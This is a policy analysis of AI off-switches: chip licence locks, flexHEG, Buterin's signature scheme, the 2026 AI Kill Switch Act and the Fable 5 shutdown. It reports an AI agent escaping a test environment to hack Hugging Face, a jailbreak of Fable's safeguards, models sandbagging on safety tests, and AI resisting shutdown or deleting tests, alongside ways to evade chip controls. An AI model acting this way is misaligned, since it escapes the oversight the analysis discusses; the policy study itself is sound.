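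Any fixed limit also becomes less strict over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about 10^24 in two years, and the 10,000 chips could train it in a little over three days. At the higher rate, three chips could do it in a month. The estimates are too far apart for precise planning, but even at the lower rate, regulators would have to keep reducing the limit.

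### Chips already in use

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year. NVIDIA's documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary features, namely a signature check on firmware, a block on reinstalling older versions, and some memory that the owner cannot easily alter. It was unclear how much of that memory was free to record used licences, but Petrie guessed tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would be enough for weekly licences for just under two years.

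*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that the same work would take one to three years. Both estimates assume that the chipmaker will cooperate, but NVIDIA has opposed mandated off-switches.

Owners would also have to install the firmware, and few would choose to install something that can stop their chips. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future exports. That could persuade a large cloud company, but not someone in Shenzhen with smuggled H100s, who has no export approval to lose and probably no warranty. Firmware licences are therefore much more useful for chips still in the factory than for those already smuggled.

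A lock in firmware gives some owners a reason to avoid security updates. If one official version has a flaw that lets the chip skip the licence check, an owner can keep that version and use the flaw indefinitely. The manufacturer can fix the flaw in the next version but cannot make the owner install it.

### New hardware, old stock and rival makers

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that secure hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published two and a half years later, gives the same range for protection against the most capable states, so completion does not seem to have come any closer. If companies began development in January 2027 and the new chips took another four years to spread, secure licensing would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

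Meanwhile the number of chips without locks keeps growing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 100,000 would be enough for ten clusters of the size in the example above.

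How much the old chips matter depends on the purpose of the rule. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, the unlocked chips would provide only a sixteenth of the total after 40 months, and their owners would find it increasingly hard to keep up with the leading AI companies. But 10,000 old chips could still perform 10^25 operations a month, which matters if that much computation is dangerous in itself. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, but owners would have good reason to run unlocked ones longer, since a pause would make them more valuable.

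O'Gara and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own chip projects, so a lock that fits only NVIDIA's designs would not cover those companies' chips. A rule aimed at the few factories that make the most advanced chips would cover most of these designs.

It would not cover factories in China. Ansari cites assessments ranging from Chinese chipmaking being generations behind in important areas to Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Locks might also drive more foreign buyers to Huawei than location checks would, because a locked chip could stop working during a dispute with the US government.

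### When a licence fails by mistake

Training a large model ties thousands of chips together, and the failure of one can interrupt them all. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could add up in a large cluster. If each of 10,000 chips had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of wrongly rejecting a valid licence, there would be one failure a day on average. Companies regularly save their progress in case a chip breaks, so each failure would lose only the time since the last save, plus the time needed to restart.

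Petrie's security blocks make this requirement much stricter. A cluster of 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each contains 100 million blocks, and a fault in any of them could spoil a calculation. Limiting false stops to one a day would require each block to have a daily failure rate of no more than 1 in 100 million. Petrie replies that designers already manage similar risks with the many other components in a chip. That is plausible, but customers will want to see it demonstrated.

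In the worst case, someone would destroy every copy of the signing key, and the chips would stop working permanently once their last licences ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If someone stole the key, they could issue unlimited licences and nobody could stop the chips. Engineers could not replace the public key because it is part of the circuit, but using different keys for different batches would limit the damage. An attacker could also shut the chips down without the key by keeping the key-holder's servers offline until the licences expired.

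### Could the lock withstand a state?

Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. At that price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, which would leave the project nearly $69,000 per chip to defeat the locks, more than twice the price of the chip itself.

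Ansari expects companies that want to evade the rules to look mostly for flaws in software, and well-funded private groups to attack some chips physically. A government would have more money and better laboratories, but even a state would struggle to take apart and alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari sees a more serious danger in a state tampering with the design or the factory, because one hidden flaw would then affect a whole production run.

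Researchers with physical access have broken secure enclaves in commercial server processors. *AI Security Priorities* notes that the current American standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic equipment was not designed with state attackers in mind. According to O'Gara and colleagues, much of the research on stronger protection concerns small devices such as smart cards. An AI chip, however, draws hundreds of watts, so any sealed case around it has to release heat while still keeping attackers out.

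In an agreement between rival states, each side would also have to depend on hardware it did not design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts untrusted suppliers among the severe difficulties of using features built into chips. China would have to believe that an American chip contained no hidden switch besides the agreed one, and the United States would have to believe that a Huawei chip stopped working when its licence ran out.

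### Inspectors instead of locks

Supporters of a treaty reply that inspection can make up for weak hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing. Ansari rates inspection as possible now, while hardware off-switches still need research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let large data centres stay where they are, in private ownership, if they accepted monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching separate devices to existing chips to measure their power use or record the data they exchange. Inspectors and cameras would make it hard for the host country to tamper with the chips. If the monitors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator could cut the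 power to the whole building from one point. *The Closing Window* treats this as a last resort because it would also stop permitted uses of AI.

This reply is convincing for data centres that inspectors can enter, where a lock that shows signs of tampering may be good enough because somebody will check it. It is much weaker for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. An owner who divided that many chips among four ordinary buildings might escape notice. With no inspector to see the damage, the lock would have to resist tampering for as long as the chips were useful.

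Licences are therefore most attractive where they are hardest to make secure. Two governments that agreed on a pause and let in each other's inspectors could do without licences, at least for the data centres they had declared. A government that wants to stop smuggled chips from running in an unknown warehouse has few alternatives to a lock that works without inspection. Most chips might not have such a lock for years.

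### Stopping a company by not signing

A licence also lets an official stop a company just by leaving its request unanswered, whereas a switch triggered by command requires someone to give an order, which the company can challenge. A company that had criticised the government might have its training run ruined by a delay without ever receiving a refusal.

Ansari warns that established AI companies could influence the regulator to keep out competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse central control over computing power. Countries that import their chips would worry similarly about the country that signs the licences. Ansari therefore rates remote disablement as politically "speculative", even though engineers could probably build it.

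The key-holder's power could also grow after the chips were installed. Petrie suggests that later versions of the security blocks might permit only particular models or approved kinds of work. The key-holder would then decide which programs could run, as well as how much computing each owner could do.

A law could require the key-holder to renew every licence unless it gave reasons for refusing, and could let a court order the key-holder to sign a licence. The court would have to rule before the chips stopped. It might have a few weeks if licences were monthly, but it would have a few hours if they were daily, as a government would want for a quick pause.

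## Dividing the key: flexible guarantees and Buterin's weekly signatures

Dividing the key among several parties can keep an official from stopping a company by ignoring its licence request. Clipper's designers divided each key between two agencies, but both answered to the same president. Two newer proposals would divide control of AI chips among parties with less reason to cooperate in abusing it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let rival states jointly approve the rules a chip enforces. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a blunter scheme, in which almost every large AI chip in the world would stop unless three international bodies all signed a weekly permission.

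### A second processor in a sealed case

The idea of flexHEG came from the researcher David Dalrymple. A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set out an early version. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Dalrymple, developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) for ARIA, a British government research funder.

The design puts a small computer, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, and encrypt and sign whatever leaves. If the designers configure it to enforce rules, it can also stop the chip from working.

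A sealed case surrounds both processors. If its sensors detect someone trying to break in, it wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. The 2024 memo suggested using nanothermite, an explosive powder, with a powered circuit to keep it from igniting. Letting the battery run down would destroy the chip, so an owner could not defeat the sensors that way, but forgetting to charge the battery would also destroy it. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

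In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) would accept a case that reveals tampering without disabling the chip, as long as owners only have to prove what their chips have done. A chip that enforces rules needs a case that disables the chip before the owner breaks through.

### Proving a claim without showing the data

An AI company might agree to prove that it had respected a limit on training, but not to show a rival government how it trained its model. FlexHEG would use signed receipts for this. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 3, 2 and 4 × 10^24 operations to one model. Their guarantee processors sign receipts for these operations and pass them on with the partial results. The last processor adds up the operations, gets 9 × 10^24, and signs a statement that training the model took fewer than 10^25. A regulator who checks the signature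 can confirm that the company kept to the limit without seeing the exact total, the data or the model's design.

Receipts could also show which devices had received a copy of the model, or let an auditor confirm later which data the company had used. Safety tests could run inside the sealed hardware, so that the company would not see the questions and the tester would not see the model. Researchers have built a prototype of such a test with existing secure chips. An owner could also prove that it had not trained a large model in a given month by accounting for everything its chips did, including idle time. That proof would cover only chips with guarantee processors, so it would not reveal whether the owner also had ordinary chips.

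The chip cannot verify some claims because it cannot detect what people do with its results. A search for security flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A company could also train several models that each stay under the limit and then combine them into one larger system. Petrie and colleagues suggest lower limits, and reports to regulators that would reveal many similar training runs at once. These measures would make this workaround harder, though a determined company could probably still gain something from it.

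### What the designers have not solved

The 2024 memo promised a great deal of privacy because the chips would enforce the rules themselves, without a central registry, location checks or human inspections. Less than a year later, Petrie and colleagues judged this probably infeasible for early versions. Nobody would have good reason to trust a new case completely until it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to examine some of the chips, and for that they would need to know who owned the chips and where they were.

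The physical protection is unfinished. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on sale had the highest American rating for tamper resistance, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But these were modules for storing keys, which have less heat to get rid of than an AI chip.

The software has gaps too. Petrie and colleagues call reliable safety testing a very difficult open problem, because a company can train a model to do badly on purpose on tests of dangerous abilities. Many safety rules are also too vague for a chip to check. For example, a rule that a model must not deceive people would have to become a precise calculation that the guarantee processor could run without human help.

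Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large data centres by 2027. They estimated that building it into all the leading chips might take one to four years, and that the older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for the most advanced AI work. Adding the processors and cases to existing chips would be faster but less secure.

Progress has been slow. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post from around early 2026, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but that none was still active. A few start-ups were working on related protection. The post attributes the slow progress to the cost of the work and no obvious way to make money from it.

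### How states would change the rules

The factory would put the public keys of several approvers, probably major states or groups of states, into each guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a basic procedure for changing the rules:

1. The approvers agree on new rules and all of them sign the firmware that contains them.
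2. The guarantee processor checks every signature before it installs the firmware, and then refuses to go back to an older version.
3. The firmware carries an expiry date, perhaps three months away. If the owner has not installed a newer version by then, the chip locks.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the current ones.

A majority can keep the existing rules in force, but changing them requires everyone's consent. A state can therefore block a new restriction it dislikes, but cannot shut down the world's chips by walking out of the negotiations. If every renewal needed every state's signature, a state that had secretly found a way round the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's while its own kept working.

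A majority of approvers could abuse the power to extend the old rules. After all the approvers had signed a stricter rule, the majority could secretly extend the old one and use it in their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking each approver's signing key inside a device that numbers its signatures and cannot issue two that conflict. They leave the details to further research.

For a switch aimed at particular owners, they suggest going further and letting a chip run with a licence from any one of several states. A government that wanted to silence a company would then have to persuade all the other states to refuse it a licence too. This protects well against persecution, but it makes a pause nearly impossible, because one state could keep every chip running.

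### One signature for every chip

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin says he would first try making people who use, supply or build AI legally liable for the damage it does. He would turn to hardware controls only if he became convinced liability was too weak. Their aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if AI close to superintelligence began acting in ways that risked catastrophe.

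Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let the chip run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. Consumer hardware such as laptops would be exempt.

Buterin's three bodies would sign a single message each week that applied to all chips, in effect "chips may run in week 31", and contained nothing about who owned them. This is very different from an ordinary operating licence. In Petrie's design for off-switches, each licence contains a random number from one chip, so it works only on that chip.

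If the governments behind the three bodies wanted to punish a company that had criticised them, they could not withhold permission from it alone, because it can use the same signatures as its competitors. To stop its chips, they would have to withhold the signatures from everyone, including companies and laboratories in their own countries.

They might secretly give the signatures only to favoured companies, but a single leaked copy would let everybody else keep running their chips too. Buterin suggests that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, so that secret signatures would not work. This could be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

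This prevents the signers from discriminating, but a government could still seize a company's chips, cut off its electricity or refuse to let it buy new ones. The rule also requires all the chips to contain the same public keys. Separate keys for different batches, a precaution against theft, would let the signers stop one batch and leave the others running.

A message that works on every chip cannot contain a fresh random number from each, so the chip needs another way to reject old messages, most obviously a clock. The clock would have to be as hard to tamper with as the rest of the lock, because an owner who could stop it could run the chip for years on one week's signatures.

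### Wrongful stops and wrongful running

If chips need all three signatures to run, they are unlikely to run when they should not, but fairly likely to stop when they should keep running. Suppose each body has an independent 10 per cent chance over a year of failing or falling under somebody's control, and that it then does the opposite of what it should.

If the chips ought to be running, a body that goes wrong withholds its signature. One is enough to stop them:

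1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

If the chips ought to be stopped, a body that goes wrong signs. They run only if all three do so:

0.1³ = 0.1%

If any two signatures were enough, either mistake would require at least two bodies to go wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

| Signatures needed | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of wrongful running |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
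| Any one | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The top row is Buterin's rule, and the bottom row is how Aarne and Petrie's licence would work with three states.

Moving from two signatures to three raises the chance of a wrongful stop by 24.3 percentage points and lowers the chance of wrongful running by 2.7 points, a ratio of nine to one. If a pause were the right decision half the time, the third signature would be worthwhile only if wrongful running were more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful stop. If a pause were right in one year out of a hundred, wrongful running would have to be about 900 times as harmful. Someone who expects wrongful running to end civilisation can easily accept that ratio, but two signatures look much better if the likely result is a dangerous model that its developer could still switch off.

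Because Buterin's design is fail-closed, any signer can stop the chips by withholding its signature, or do so accidentally by losing its key. A fail-open design would not give signers this veto, but owners could block the order to stop.

A weekly deadline also requires great reliability, because the three bodies would have to produce 156 signatures a year. To keep the yearly chance of an accidental stop below 10 per cent, each body could miss no more than about one deadline in 1,500. If any two of the three signatures were enough, the same reliability would bring the yearly risk below one in 10,000. A grace period of a few weeks would also help, but it would delay a deliberate pause by the same amount.

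### When the signers fail together

These calculations assume that institutions fail independently, but real ones rarely do. Three international bodies might buy the same signing equipment, depend on the same governments for money or believe the same false alarm.

If half of each body's 10 per cent risk comes from a single cause that affects all three at once, the chance that all three wrongly sign rises from 0.1 to about 5 per cent, and the chance that at least two do so rises to 5.8 per cent. Requiring the third signature then reduces the chance of wrongful running only from 5.8 to about 5 per cent, but still more than triples the chance of a wrongful stop, from 5.8 to 19.2 per cent.

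The choice of signers therefore matters at least as much as their number. Buterin sensibly requires that one body have no military affiliation, but a civilian agency that depends on the same governments as the other two would add little. He does not name the three bodies, and it is hard to think of three that are independent and technically skilled enough and that both Washington and Beijing would trust.

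Reducing the harm from a wrongful stop may be easier than finding perfect signers. Aarne and Petrie describe a "baseline ruleset", a limited mode that a chip would enter when its permission expired. Small groups of chips could still run anything, and larger groups could run work that the authorities had already approved. For example, a hospital could keep using its diagnostic model while a company had to suspend a large training run. But the manufacturer could not reliably update this mode later, so a mistake in it might last as long as the chip.

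### The factory behind the signatures

Dividing the signing key does not protect against a government that can give orders to the manufacturer. The government could have the manufacturer put a secret extra key into the chips, or make some chips without the lock.

Aarne and Petrie would put international inspectors in the factories and distribute the finished devices at random, so that a plotter could not arrange to receive a compromised batch. Testers would also take a random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000, and examine some of them in microscopic detail. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one. If only ten were compromised, the chance would be about 1 per cent. Sampling would still be useful against a secret training project, which needs thousands of chips, but stealing a powerful model may take only one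 compromised device.

One proposal for states that cannot agree on a design is for two rival blocs to each make a guarantee processor, with the device locking if the processors disagree. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to break the rules. But either bloc could stop the chips by making its own processor disagree, which would bring back the veto in a form that is harder to detect.

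### Accepting a foreign veto

A great power would have strong reasons to refuse either scheme. Buterin's scheme would require the United States and China to let a body that neither controlled shut down their data centres. Petrie and colleagues admit that states could see binding international rules as violating their sovereignty.

Buterin replies that if the world has to limit people, it should limit everyone equally, because an attempt by one side to dominate would be dangerous. This is a good answer to the complaint that hardware controls favour the United States. But the leading country would still have reason to object, because a pause would most set back whoever has the most chips, and a country that was behind might withhold its signature to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie see some value in such a veto, which they suggest could give lagging states the leverage to make the leaders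 slow down or share their technology, though the leaders are unlikely to find this attractive.

Aarne and Petrie warn that if countries gave up their veto and two votes out of three could change the rules, two of them could collude to slow down a type of chip used mainly by the third. Buterin's single message for all chips would largely prevent this, since two bodies could not stop the third country's chips without stopping their own. Requiring any two signatures on such a message therefore looks like a better compromise than either original proposal, though each country would have to accept that the other two might refuse to pause.

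*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a simpler inducement for countries that import their chips, which is to sell advanced chips only to states whose AI regulation an international agency has certified. This would not work on a country with its own advanced chip factories. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such a country could leave the agreement by making chips without locks, although the time this took would give the others a chance to react.

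They use a simple model of two rivals to ask whether either would leave. If the value of staying in the agreement is 1, staying is rational when:

value of winning the AI race × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to leave wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state should stay unless leaving first gives it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 per cent. In the model, losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. A state that expected to live tolerably well after losing would be more willing to leave.

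Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only verified what their owners had done. If one side cheated and the other found out, the honest side could respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips. If the chips enforced the rules, the honest side's chips would stay restricted while the cheat got ahead. Aarne and Petrie's best answer to the foreign-veto objection is therefore to drop the veto, which also means giving up a hardware-enforced pause.

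### Rules that grow after adoption

FlexHEG is flexible so governments can respond to dangers nobody has foreseen. The same flexibility would let them add rules against encrypted messages or banned books if all the approvers agreed. Requiring unanimity protects states from each other, but it would not stop a restriction on citizens that every government wanted.

Dalrymple's original idea was to include permanent limits on what future rules could require, such as a ban on making the chip report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible in early versions, because engineers would have to define a term like "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to detect one, and enforce the definition with firmware that had no mistakes and could never change. They add that officials might not agree to restrict themselves anyway. They would also keep enforcement off personal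 communication devices, but a later government could break that policy promise.

Another option is to let owners refuse updates. They would then accept only updates that gave them more freedom, so the rules would have to be strict at the start. Owners could also refuse security fixes.

Buterin relies partly on the inconvenience of having to go online every week for a signature, which he argues would create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer hardware. This is unconvincing, because most phones and laptops are online every day. The requirement would be much more annoying for the owner of a secure data centre kept off the internet. Building the check into fixed circuits on industrial chips would protect better against expansion, but the check could never be corrected.

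### Exemptions for armed forces

Buterin believes that armed forces are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and that governments exempt their own armed forces from safety regulation by default. This is one of his main reasons for putting the pause in hardware, because a signature that works on all chips or none does not allow the exception for the defence ministry that a law could contain.

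That answer holds only if the armed forces use the same chips as everyone else. A defence ministry could order some without the lock or keep a stock of older ones. Buterin suggests random inspections, but a ministry that wanted a secret exemption would have reason to keep inspectors out. Aarne and Petrie propose that military data centres could stay disconnected and release only short signed statements that they had complied. This would protect their secrets, but it would reveal nothing about a data centre the ministry had not disclosed. Petrie and colleagues call it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody replaces the controlled chip in drones and other weapons when a war starts.

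An exemption would do more harm under Buterin's rule than under an ordinary regulation. A government with enough unlocked military chips, and influence over one of the three bodies, could have that body withhold its signature. Civilian data centres worldwide, including those of its rivals, would stop while its own military research continued. Neither proposal has a convincing defence against this. Buterin acknowledges that his scheme has "holes" and considers it only a temporary measure, since he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now.

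## Ordering the company instead of the chip: the AI Kill Switch Act

Locks inside AI chips would take years to develop and spread, and Buterin's scheme would also need rival governments to cooperate. When the dangerous system belongs to a company on a government's own territory, it is much simpler for officials to order the company to turn it off. In July 2026 two members of Congress proposed a permanent power to do this. The Trump administration had already done it a month earlier, without a new law, by sending a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models.

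### Who would need a switch

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would cover an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

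Read literally, the revenue test excludes a completely new model until at least the following January, because the model earned nothing the year before. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The same clause would let the department extend the law to smaller companies without another vote in Congress.

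Each company would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, DHS would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

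### What counts as losing control

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
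- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Most of the bill's examples of lost control are serious, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission. But the definition is wider and does not require any harm. An AI assistant that is told to fix a bug and instead deletes the test that detects it is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. A Secretary of Homeland Security who wanted a pretext for an order might therefore find one quickly.

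Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so shutting down a whole model over a deleted test should fail in court. But the company would have to obey first. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

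No judge would have to approve the order beforehand, and the bill sets no expiry date for it. DHS would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. DHS would also have to report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. In California, by contrast, officials who cut off telephone service in an emergency must apply for a court order within 24 hours.

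The bill gives customers no right of appeal, even though an order could require the company to suspend particular accounts that DHS has identified. The grounds for suspending an account include a risk that the user will break the company's terms of service.

A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. At that rate, a company that had only just met the revenue test would lose a year's income from the model in 25 days. Other violations would cost up to $2 million a day.

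In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in January, when he would become the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House controlled by his party. He was also preparing a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*.

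### The test that reached Hugging Face

In mid-July Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The agent turned out to belong to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined a GPT model with another that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI said in a blog post that the incident began in an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", to measure their skill at cyberattacks. The agent got out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI called this "unprecedented" and said it was strengthening the protections for its training and evaluations.

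Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Their draft is dated 13 July, so the incident seems to have added urgency to a bill they had already written.

The bill probably would not have covered the incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties, while this breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that an agent attacking another company is no longer in one. It could add that OpenAI was already selling the GPT model. A court might accept these arguments, but the bill should clearly cover an incident that its sponsors used to promote it.

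Even with clearer wording, an order would probably have come too late. DHS could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the agent until someone identified it as OpenAI's, and OpenAI had strong reasons to stop it without an order. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long to allow DHS to interrupt one.

The case for requiring companies to build a switch in advance is stronger than the case for letting DHS order its use. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control. A company under commercial pressure might put off building and testing a switch, and discover only in an emergency that it doesn't work. This argument does not depend on trusting DHS, because the company would have the switch whether or not the department ever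 gave an order.

### Copies that the company cannot recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone with suitable computers run it. After that, the developer no longer controls the model (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). DHS could order a large American company to stop offering a published model to its customers, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep running it. The Act would probably not cover a developer that published the weights without running the model for customers.

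Preventing the publication of model weights would raise constitutional problems. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

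The bill would let DHS investigate abroad where other laws allow it. The department could perhaps fine a foreign company with large American sales, but it could not make a data centre in China stop running a model. The developer's switch would also not stop a model that had copied its own weights to computers outside the developer's control, which the bill counts as a loss of control. Off-switches inside AI chips might stop the copy if it were running on chips that had them.

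### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

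The order came after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported that they had got past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, who formerly ran AI policy at the White House, said this had made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the technique had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), made the report sound slightly more serious by adding that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem. The government could have settled the matter by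 publishing its evidence, or at least a summary.

On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

### Is using a model an export?

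Commerce relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. When there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach foreign military intelligence, a separate regulation lets the department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. Commerce normally keeps these letters private and had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

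Both powers concern exports, but Fable's users only send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The House had also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

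The government's best reply is probably that a user can extract a model's abilities by asking an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. With enough work, engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the export rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version as exporting the source code.

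Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer might be controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyberweapon. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but not banning harmless requests such as asking Fable to summarise a contract. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that even Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing the models.

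So the order's legal basis looks weak for ordinary users, but stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. No court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case once the models were available again, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

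A ruling might have been hard to win anyway, because the U.S. Code shields export-control decisions from ordinary court challenges, and would do the same for decisions under the Chip Security Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action* lets the government show classified evidence to the judge but not to the other side.

### A voluntary system with a penalty

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release.

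The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every company now knows what may happen if it refuses a request. A later Lawfare article by the same author, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), reports that the government had still not published its framework in October and that even which models it covered was unclear. The evidence from OpenAI supports the argument, although OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step and may have had its own reasons to cooperate.

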